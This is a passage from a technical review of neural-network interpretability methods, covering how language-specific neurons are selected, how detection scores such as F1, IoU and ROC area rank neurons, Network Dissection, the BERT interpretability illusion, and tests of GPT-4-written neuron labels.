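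Another way to remove such differences is to match the inputs. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the same prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish to keep the meaning constant. For each sparse autoencoder feature, they divided the difference between two languages' mean activations by the sum of the two standard deviations. They multiplied the result by a measure of how far increasing the feature pushed the model toward words of the target language, so a selective feature with no such effect scored zero.

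### How Tang and colleagues selected language-specific neurons

The best-known use of activation probability is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages through several language models and counted a neuron as active whenever its activation was above zero. They then computed the entropy of each neuron's activation probabilities across the seven languages and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

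To exclude neurons that were rarely active, they also required a high activation probability in at least one language. The cutoff was the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model. This guards against high scores that arise by chance from a few activations, but it also excludes a neuron that responds reliably to a single French verb ending and nothing else.

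A neuron with low entropy can be specific to more than one language. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of the other six languages has an entropy of 1.78 bits. One that is active on 60% of French and 60% of Spanish tokens, and on no others, has an entropy of 1 bit, so it ranks as more specific. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that the method counts such a neuron as specific to both languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues found about 23,000 language-specific neurons, but the counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500 because some neurons are counted for more than one language.

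To test the neurons, Tang and colleagues set their activations to zero. In general, this raised the model's perplexity mostly in the language whose neurons they had zeroed. When they computed the entropy from mean activations instead of activation probabilities, the damage spread to other languages. They also had GPT-4 grade LLaMA-2 70B's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10:

| | Chinese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
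|---|---|---|---|
| No neurons zeroed | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| Random neurons zeroed | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
| Chinese neurons zeroed | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| French neurons zeroed | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish neurons zeroed | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

The neurons matter more than random ones, but those for French and Spanish are hardly specific to one language. Zeroing the Spanish neurons damaged French answers almost as much as zeroing the French neurons did.

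Tang and colleagues also steered the model by raising the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text. This increased the share of Indonesian questions it answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

### Later tests of language-specific neurons

Later studies have adopted LAPE widely, but its results depend on several choices. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies it to programming languages, calls it "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies the share of neurons kept from 1% to 5%. The list of languages also matters, since a neuron active on French and Hindi looks specific to French if nobody tests Hindi. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried a criterion that doesn't depend on this list. It uses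 how often a neuron's activation exceeds a high percentile, rather than zero, and it selected largely different neurons than LAPE did.

The threshold of zero also misses some neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations in each language and selects neurons whose distributions barely overlap. Between 63% and 72% of the English neurons it finds have a negative mean activation on English text, so LAPE would treat them as mostly inactive.

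This may help explain why Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. They had suggested that a model trained mainly on English needs fewer neurons for English. But in Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the English neurons selected by LAPE did no measurable damage to English, while ablating those selected by overlap did a lot of damage. Part of overlap's advantage might come from the intervention, which moves each neuron to its average in other languages and so moves neurons with well-separated distributions the furthest. However, moving random neurons by the same number of standard deviations had only about 1% of the effect.

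The same study shows that activation frequency depends on where in the network a researcher measures the neuron. In many recent models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, and LAPE uses only one of them, the gate. The gate is positive about 25% of the time, with large differences between languages. The full product is positive about 50% of the time in every language, so its entropy does little to distinguish one neuron from another. Selecting neurons by the product lowered the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages from 22.8 to 4.5 for LAPE, and from 274 to 194 for the overlap method.

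LAPE neurons seem to matter more for writing in a language than for choosing the right answer in it. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) zeroed these neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Accuracy stayed at 45.8% in English, fell from 34.7% to 34.1% in Chinese, and rose from 37.2% to 38.3% in Vietnamese. Zeroing the same number of random neurons hurt accuracy more in all three languages. The overlap study found a small effect on multiple-choice reading questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where ablating LAPE neurons lowered accuracy by 2.75 percentage points in the target language and by almost nothing in the others.

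Mondal and colleagues tried to use the neurons to improve performance in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese. Neither changing the activations nor fine-tuning the neurons gave consistent gains, and fine-tuning random neurons worked about as well. In one case, they set Llama 3.1's Chinese neurons to their average activation on Chinese text, much as Tang and colleagues had done for steering. This cut the share of exactly correct answers on a question-answering test from 56% to 10%.

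They also argue that zero is not a true "off" setting, because zeroing neurons did little harm to task performance. Their results support this better for the neurons chosen by percentile, where the Chinese score fell only to 55%, than for the LAPE neurons, where it fell to 33%.

Such failures may occur because LAPE finds neurons that indicate which language is present rather than neurons that process it. *Language Unalignability* (2026) suggests this explanation after training neurons selected for related languages did not improve translation of Yami, an Austronesian language. Its experiments neither confirm the explanation nor rule it out. Control over the output language also seems to be spread over many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language-specific neurons but none that controls the output language by itself.

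A neuron that is active mainly on Hindi text may respond to the script rather than the language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, rewrote sentences from languages such as Hindi in the Latin alphabet and ran LAPE again. It selected mostly different neurons for the rewritten text. The overlap (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English neurons was close to zero. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the selection much less, and the overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai.

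The result suggests that many "Hindi" neurons respond to Devanagari, Hindi's usual script. The models' inability to read romanised text can't fully explain it, because the larger models translated such text reasonably well and showed the same pattern. Language and script always occur together in ordinary Hindi text, so no statistic computed on that text alone can separate their effects. French and Spanish share an alphabet, so script can't explain differences in activation between them. The small effect of shuffling suggests that these differences depend more on vocabulary and spelling than on grammar.

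## Precision, recall, overlap and correlation

Comparing activation frequencies can make neuron B look better than neuron A, even though nearly all of B's activations are false alarms. Judging a neuron as a detector requires both precision and recall. Most researchers want a single score that reflects both, and the choice of score can reverse the ranking of two neurons.

### Scores for neurons A and B

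The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IoU), or overlap, divides the inputs that have the property and activate the neuron by the inputs that do at least one of these:

IoU = both present ÷ (both present + active only + property only)

F1 equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so the two scores rank any set of labels in the same order. Neither score depends on the cell of the two-by-two table for inputs that lack the property and leave the neuron silent, so adding a million such inputs would not change either one.

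Informedness and balanced accuracy do use that cell. They compare recall with the false-positive rate, which is the share of inputs without the property that activate the neuron:

false-positive rate = active only ÷ (active only + neither)

informedness = recall − false-positive rate

balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) ÷ 2

All these scores depend on a threshold. To avoid choosing one, a researcher can lower the threshold step by step and plot recall against the false-positive rate, which gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve is the probability that a random input with the property activates the neuron more strongly than a random input without it, counting ties as half. An unrelated neuron scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall instead, and for an unrelated neuron the area under it roughly equals the base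 rate.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the activation and the property rise and fall together. It needs no threshold either, but for a neuron that is simply on or off it becomes

correlation = (both present − share active × base rate) ÷ √(share active × share silent × base rate × (1 − base rate))

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.035 |
| Intersection over union | 0.43 | 0.018 |
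| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.38 | 0.016 |
| Informedness | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.79 | 0.93 |

B does better in the last three rows, and A does better in the others. For an on-or-off neuron, informedness equals the difference of means and the ROC area equals balanced accuracy, so the last three rows contain only one result.

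The ROC area favours B because, like the difference of means, it doesn't depend on the base rate. It compares an input that has the property with one that lacks it, and B usually ranks the two correctly. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area in settings where the proportion of false alarms must be controlled, because the measure doesn't reflect the base rate.

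The ROC area also depends on which variable predicts the other. If the researcher uses the label to predict whether the neuron is active, A's ROC area is still 0.79, because A's property is exactly as common as A's activity. B's falls from 0.93 to 0.51, barely better than chance, because only 90 of the 5,000 inputs that activate B have its property. Both versions appear in the literature.

Scores that depend on the base rate have their own drawback, because they change with the make-up of the test dataset. If half the inputs had B's property, and B kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its IoU would be 0.86 instead of 0.018, and its correlation would be 0.85 instead of 0.12. The low figures describe B's performance as a detector only if the property is equally rare among the inputs the network will receive in use. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly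 Detection* (2026) adds that the on-or-off form of correlation can become unstable under extreme imbalance, because it depends on the threshold.

### Network Dissection

The best-known use of overlap is *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), a method for labelling channels in image networks. Its test dataset, Broden, combines several image collections and covers nearly 1,200 properties, including colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so the dataset records, for example, where a dog appears in a picture.

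The method treats each channel as an attempt to outline a property:

1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's grid of activations.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the channel's activations exceed, over all images and positions.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labeled image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each property, add up the pixels over all the images and compute the IoU between the marked pixels and the labeled ones.

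The property with the highest IoU becomes the label, and the channel counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

This cut-off is low. A channel can reach it with precision and recall both at 7.7%, so that more than nine-tenths of the pixels it marks don't belong to the property. Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by reporting that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. That is a good defence for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it doesn't show that any particular channel deserves to be called a "detector".

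The fixed 0.5% threshold also limits which properties can be matched to a channel. If a channel marks 0.5% of the pixels, its IoU can't reach 0.04 for a property that covers less than 0.02% of them or more than 12.5%, as a common colour might. Neuron B has a similar problem, because it is active on 5% of inputs, fifty times as many as have its property. Even with perfect recall, its IoU would be only 0.02. If the inputs with the property were the ones that activated B most strongly, a higher threshold would make it a good detector, but a table made at a single threshold can't show this.

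Bau and colleagues asked human raters whether each label described the 15 image patches that most activated a channel. Among the channels that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few labels for simple visual patterns. Since the raters saw only strongly activating patches, this check measures precision, not recall.

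Bau and colleagues tested whether single channels are special by replacing the 256 channels of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The next layer could undo this rotation exactly, so the categories were as readable from the whole layer as before. But the number of distinct properties with a detector fell by 80%. This means the channels line up with human categories much better than arbitrary directions do.

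### The monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet

In a 2020 paper, Gale, Martin and colleagues compared several detection scores on the same units. They scored 5,210 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classifies correctly. One score was precision among the 60 images that activate a unit most. Zhou and colleagues had earlier called a unit an object detector if this precision exceeded 0.75.

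The number of AlexNet units that qualify as class detectors depends on the measure. In layer fc7, 14 units had a precision above 0.9, and 1,487 of the 2,239 units had a class selectivity index above 0.9. But no unit met the strictest standard, that every image of a class activates the unit more than any image from outside the class. Gale and colleagues also measured a graded version of this standard, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than every image from outside the class. The best unit in the three layers, fc7.255, scored 0.08 on this measure, although its precision was 0.97.

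That strict score is too harsh to settle the matter, because a single odd photograph can sharply lower it. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, also covers the output layer, where each unit stands for one class by design. The goldfinch unit, one of the best in that layer, scored 0.084 before the final step that converts the outputs into probabilities, and 0.952 after it. By this standard, fc7.255 does about as well as an AlexNet unit explicitly trained to represent a class.

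The scores differ most clearly for unit fc6.1199. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 are monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98, and its class selectivity index is 0.92. Both scores suggest that the unit detects monarchs, but its recall is only 0.05 at the threshold that selects those 60 images, because the dataset contains 1,241 monarchs. Monarch images produce activations across the unit's whole range. The 2019 paper reports that their most common activation by far is exactly zero, which 72 of them produce.

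Lowering the threshold catches more monarchs at the price of many false alarms. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which for this unit was 0.82, and reported that over 99% of the images above it were not monarchs. Their own counts suggest a slightly lower figure:

- At most 1,169 of the 1,241 monarchs lie above any positive threshold, so recall is at most 0.94.
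- An informedness of 0.82 then implies a false-positive rate of at most 0.12, or about 88,000 of the 720,295 other images.
- The share of false alarms is therefore at most 88,000 ÷ 89,169, or 98.7%. If recall were 0.90, the share would be 98.1%.

The correction hardly matters for the argument, since a unit that is wrong 98 times in 100 is no better a detector than one that is wrong 99 times. The choice of threshold matters more. Informedness gives equal weight to 1% of the monarchs and 1% of the other images, so one extra monarch detected offsets up to 580 extra false alarms. Maximising informedness was therefore bound to give a low threshold for such a rare class, just as informedness favours neuron B.

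The unit would score better at a threshold between the two extremes. In the 2019 paper, 95 of the unit's top 100 images are monarchs, including 36 of the 40 images ranked from 61 to 100. F1 is 0.09 for the top 60 and 0.14 for the top 100. Precision is still high at that point, so F1 would probably keep rising for a while as the threshold fell further. The published figures don't show where it peaks.

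Gale and colleagues also examined the units that Network Dissection had ranked highest for "bus" in three image networks. Among the 60 images that most activated each unit, the share from a bus class was 0%, 27% and 53%. These shares may be low partly because the dataset changed, since an ImageNet photograph has one class label and may show a bus without being labeled as one. Still, none of the three units would count as a detector by the 0.75 standard.

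Gale and colleagues concede that what counts as an object detector is partly a question of terminology. Saying that fc6.1199 detects monarchs could mean only that its strongest activations reliably indicate a monarch, which is true. Most readers would probably take it to mean that the unit also finds most of the monarchs, which it can't do without tens of thousands of false alarms.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

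Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of these scores, drawn from 19 earlier studies and from standard statistics, by checking whether each gives a correct label a higher score than one that is too narrow or too broad. For example, "black cat" is too narrow for a neuron that responds to all cats, and "animal" is too broad for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

Their two tests imitate these errors by altering the marks that record which inputs have the property. The missing-labels test removes half of the marks at random. The extra-labels test, which the weighted form of pointwise mutual information failed on real neurons, adds marks to random inputs until there are twice as many. In both cases, the score should fall. Applied to neuron A, the tests give these results:

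| | Correct marks | Half removed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| IoU | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Correlation | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.645 |

Precision rises slightly when the marks double, because a few of the extra marks are on inputs that activate the neuron. Recall doesn't change when half the marks disappear, because the inputs still marked are a random sample of the originals. The ROC area falls in both tests, but only by 0.007 when marks are missing. For neuron B, whose property is much rarer, it would fall by 0.0002.

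Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, including image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a property perfectly. They rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1. To pass a test, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, on average across settings. They also checked how well each score identified the correct labels for neurons whose function is known, such as output neurons that stand for a class. They scored every pairing of neuron and label and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect.

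The table below gives their results for real neurons. It uses "precision" and "recall" as defined here, which is the reverse of their usage.

| Score | Falls when half the marks are removed | Falls when marks are doubled | Result on known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Precision-recall area, label predicts neuron | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
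| F1 and IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Recall | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| ROC area, label predicts neuron | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| ROC area, neuron predicts property | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Difference of means | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Precision | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |

Five scores pass both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and IoU. The area under the precision-recall curve passes clearly only when the label is used to predict the neuron. When the neuron is used to predict the label, it passes on real neurons but fails on simulated ones whose property is present in half the inputs.

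Most of the failures occur with rare properties. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when a property is present, but the labels mark twice as many inputs as they should, so half the marks are wrong. If the property is present in 10% of inputs, balanced accuracy with the label as predictor falls from 1 to 0.944. If it is present in 0.1%, balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995, because the false marks are a tiny share of the inputs that leave the neuron silent. IoU falls to 0.5 in both cases. More scores passed the tests in a dataset of bird photographs where every property was present in at least 5% of images. Sparse autoencoder features tend to be active very rarely, so the choice of score matters a good deal for them.

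The results on known neurons support the same five scores, though less decisively. Recall fails the missing-labels test but comes within 0.01 of F1 here. How badly a faulty score performs depends on the candidate labels. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested the output neurons of an image network using only the 1,000 class names, precision scored 0.999. When they added neurons and labels for broader categories, precision's score fell to 0.083, because a broad label that includes a neuron's class gets as high a precision as the class itself. Correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. A study without broad candidate labels therefore can't show that precision fails to reject them.

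Random marks are a crude model of real mistakes, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one image network using real subcategories and supercategories. They call the results essentially identical. No score switched between pass and fail, but some percentages changed a lot. Using real supercategories, balanced accuracy with the label as predictor fell for 65% of neurons, compared with none for random marks.

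A good score must pass both tests, but passing them is not enough. Cosine similarity, which is correlation without first subtracting the averages, passes both. But when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation in a bird-recognition model, a change that the next layer could easily cancel out, cosine similarity's result on known neurons dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while correlation's didn't change. They recommend correlation instead. Passes are also based on averages across neurons, so a score that passes can still fail on many of them. In the output layer of a network trained to recognise places, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of neurons when labels were missing.

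None of the 18 scores can separate properties that always occur together in the test dataset, such as Hindi and its script. Output neurons, which supply most of the known answers, may also differ systematically from the hidden neurons that researchers want to label.

Researchers often use a failing score because it requires less human rating. To measure precision, raters need to mark only the inputs that activate the neuron, whereas recall, IoU and correlation require marks for the whole test dataset. Other researchers generate images from the label and compare them with ordinary images, which they treat as lacking the property. Some of the ordinary images do have it, so a score that passes the missing-labels test would penalise a correct label because of the missing marks. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on generated inputs and precision on real ones, and combining the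 two into F1.

### Mixing top examples with random ones

Another way to save money is to mark only a small sample of inputs. A random sample would contain few inputs that activate a rarely active neuron, so researchers often take half the sample from the strongest activations and half at random, but this changes what a correlation score measures. Oikarinen and colleagues tried it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. When they doubled the marks, correlation fell for only 60% of neurons, whereas without this sampling it had fallen for nearly every neuron. Its result on known neurons dropped from 0.88 to 0.66, slightly below that of precision.

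For example, suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 0.1% of inputs that show a dalmatian, and a researcher gives it a label that covers those inputs and an equal number of others. The label is right about all 25 top inputs. It is wrong only if the 25 random inputs include one of the others, which happens in about one sample in 40. In the remaining samples, it gets the same score as the correct label. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that some automatic labels for language-model neurons had very high correlations but low F1 scores. They note that a researcher can safely oversample the top inputs by weighting the results to correct the score.

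Similar sampling is still common for sparse autoencoder features. In these tests, a language model reads a feature's label and some text, and predicts whether the feature is active. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses accuracy. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes four texts that activate the feature and four that don't, and computes the harmonic mean of the shares of each group that the model classifies correctly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the ROC area on up to 50 active and 50 inactive examples.

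With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, all three scores can be high even when a label is too broad. If a feature is active on 1% of texts and its label fits those and another 1%, each inactive text has about a 1% chance of exposing the error. A test with four inactive texts would fail to expose it 96% of the time, and a test with 50 would fail 60% of the time. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* partly addresses this with a harder set of inactive examples, chosen because they activate a similar feature. These are much more likely to fit an overly broad label, but they test for only that one kind of error.

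The way researchers build the examples can also reveal the answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined test items from four public pipelines and found that some simple rules could score highly without using the label. A small model trained on only the text snippets scored 83% as high as the same model trained on both the snippets and the labels. This makes absolute scores on such tests hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that published rankings of features are wrong.

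## Examples that activate a neuron most

Detection scores test a label that someone has already proposed. To find a label in the first place, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly:

1. Run every input in the test dataset through the network and record the neuron's activation.
2. Sort the inputs by activation and keep the top ten or twenty.
3. Show these to a person or a language model and ask what they have in common.

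This requires no annotated dataset and no list of candidate labels, so it can suggest properties that nobody had thought to mark.

### The top of the activation range

The method examines very little of a neuron's activity. Neuron A is active on 5,000 of 100,000 inputs, and its top twenty are only 0.4% of those 5,000. If all twenty have the property, precision is high at a very high threshold, but recall may still be poor. The AlexNet unit with 59 monarch butterflies among its top 60 images missed 95% of monarchs at that threshold.

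Precision may also be poor among weaker activations. Suppose the 90 inputs that have neuron B's property are the ones that activate it most strongly. Every input in the top twenty then has the property, so the label would be right for B's strongest activations but wrong for the 98% of activating inputs that lack the property. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* argues that labels based on extreme activations are a good approximation for many purposes, but miss information that a network carries at other activation levels.

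Like precision, this method can't rule out a label that is too general. If a neuron responds only to zebras, its top twenty pictures also fit "animal". Pictures of horses would show that "animal" is too general, but they don't activate the neuron, so they never reach the top twenty. The method can also suggest a label that is too specific. A neuron that responds to all striped things, but most strongly to zebras, will look like a zebra neuron.

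### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The top examples also depend on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, which represents each sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and recorded its value on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

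On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to encode song titles. The sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, it seemed to encode dated historical events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a clear label for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

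To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Number annotated | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
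|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Annotators saw patterns in the neurons' top sentences nearly six times as often as in random sentences, so the patterns were not just imagined. They typically covered about seven of the ten sentences, compared with five in the random sets where annotators saw a pattern. But random directions produced patterns just as well as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit. (In AlexNet, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that random mixtures of channels matched far fewer human categories than the channels themselves.) The patterns for neurons also differed between collections, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. The sample was small, with only five to eight sets of neuron sentences from each collection,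 and both annotators saw a pattern in only three of the six sets from the novels.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations for the illusion. One is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A linear classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy, using only BERT's 768 numbers. The collections therefore occupy different regions of activation space, and the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between regions.

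Another explanation is that BERT places sentences with similar meanings close together. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are often neighbours, so they have something in common even if the direction means nothing. This would explain the result for random directions. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two sets of distances overlapped by 0.026 when annotators had seen a pattern and by 0.010 when they hadn't. The difference is significant (p = 0.0004), but both numbers are so low that it's hard to say how much of the illusion this clustering explains.

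The remaining explanation is annotator error. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set, while another reported 0.56.

A few unusual sentences also appear among the top examples for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions that lie furthest from the others made up 48% of the neurons' top-ten examples, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing the most distant 10% of questions did not eliminate the illusion.

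Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A global concept becomes more common along some direction, wherever in activation space one starts.
- A dataset-level concept becomes more common along a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it becomes more common.

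Only a global concept gives a neuron a label that should hold on new text. "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" looked for global concepts by dividing each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In any one collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than expected by chance, so BERT does encode some global concepts, but most trends in one collection don't carry over to the rest. The words with the most trends were common ones such as "can", "is" and "was", which a reader would be unlikely to notice in a list of ten sentences.

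BERT is small by current standards, and these percentages may not apply to larger models. In a model with 8 billion parameters, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that the scores of automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features still varied with the choice of text. The labels themselves stayed similar by automatic measures, whereas in BERT the labels changed completely.

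### Labels written by GPT-4

Nobody can read the top sentences for every neuron in a large model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4 and applied it to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. GPT-4 reads five excerpts, each 64 tokens long, that strongly activate the neuron, and writes a label.
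2. GPT-4 then sees only the label and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The new excerpts are either five random ones, or five random ones plus five that strongly activate the neuron. Random excerpts represent ordinary text, but may contain no token that activates the neuron. Adding strongly activating excerpts solves this, but *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) points out that the mixed test penalises predictions that are too low more than predictions that are too high, and so tends to accept labels that are too broad. The Bills team had noticed overly broad labels during the project.

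OpenAI reported that over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found an average score of 0.160 in a sample of 400 neurons. It also tested a rule that ignores both the label and the text. OpenAI's data files list each neuron's five top excerpts first, and the rule predicts an activation of 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token. The rule scored 0.227. GPT-4 never saw the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this rule. But the result means that a label can beat the average just by distinguishing top excerpts from random ones, without indicating which words activate the neuron.

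### Huang and colleagues' test of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8. They built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For the first, they used GPT-3.5 to list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence, then tested whether the neuron activated. For the second, they searched a large corpus for text that did activate the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the text fit the label. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% to be valid, and removed the rest.

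If any activation above zero counts as active, the neurons had an average recall of 0.64 and precision of 0.50 (the paper swaps the two names). So the neurons were inactive on about a third of the text that fit their labels, and about half the text that activated them didn't fit. F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

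Huang and colleagues explain that such labels could have scored so well because a few random excerpts rarely show that a label is too broad. Sentences written to fit the label usually do, as in the dalmatian example.

The test is somewhat harsh on the labels. GPT-4 wrote them from strong activations, and OpenAI said a score of 0.8 meant that a label accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Huang and colleagues, however, counted even the weakest activation. With a higher threshold, precision would probably improve, while recall would fall or stay the same. But precision on ordinary text could also be lower than 0.50, since Huang and colleagues wrote some of the test sentences to fit the label.

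Many labels were also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of all the GPT-4 labels contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". Others gave a general category followed by a narrower one, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If a neuron with that label doesn't activate on question marks, it's unclear whether the label is wrong.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the neurons as their labels suggest. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts with a predictable answer, such as "The year after 2023 is", and replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes when the year is 2000. If the neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now answer 2001. They ran similar tests on unit conversion, comparisons of numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

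They found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the expected answer, so they also changed many neurons at once. Changing neurons with high-scoring labels for the relevant concept had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones, with a modest advantage only for numbers. Changing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. The model therefore depends on neurons that respond to these concepts, but GPT-4's labels did not identify them well.

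### Synthesised images

For image networks, researchers can create a strongly activating input instead of searching for one. They start with random pixels, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjust the pixels to raise it, and repeat. The procedure adds only what increases the activation, so a dog lead won't appear merely because photographs of dogs often include one.

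But the result is a single extreme input, which may look nothing like the images that activate the neuron in practice. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) repeats Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. Suppose the neuron's activation rises with an image's probability under that kind of noise. The most probable image is plain grey, because every pixel then has its average value, so the procedure produces a grey square. But static is almost never close to plain grey. In an image with 10,000 pixels, the typical distance between static and plain grey is 100 (√10,000) times the standard deviation of one pixel. A researcher who saw only the grey square couldn't tell that the neuron responds to static.

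Leavitt and Morcos add that a striking picture can give people a strong feeling that they understand a neuron, whether or not the picture is accurate. It also encourages them to assume that the neuron has a clearly defined function in the network, which the picture can't show. Leavitt and Morcos accept such pictures as a source of hypotheses, but want researchers to turn these into predictions that could fail.

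### Contrasting examples

Inputs that nearly match the top ones but don't activate the neuron can show that a label is too general. In 2023, OpenAI found that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and then revised the label using the neuron's activations on them.

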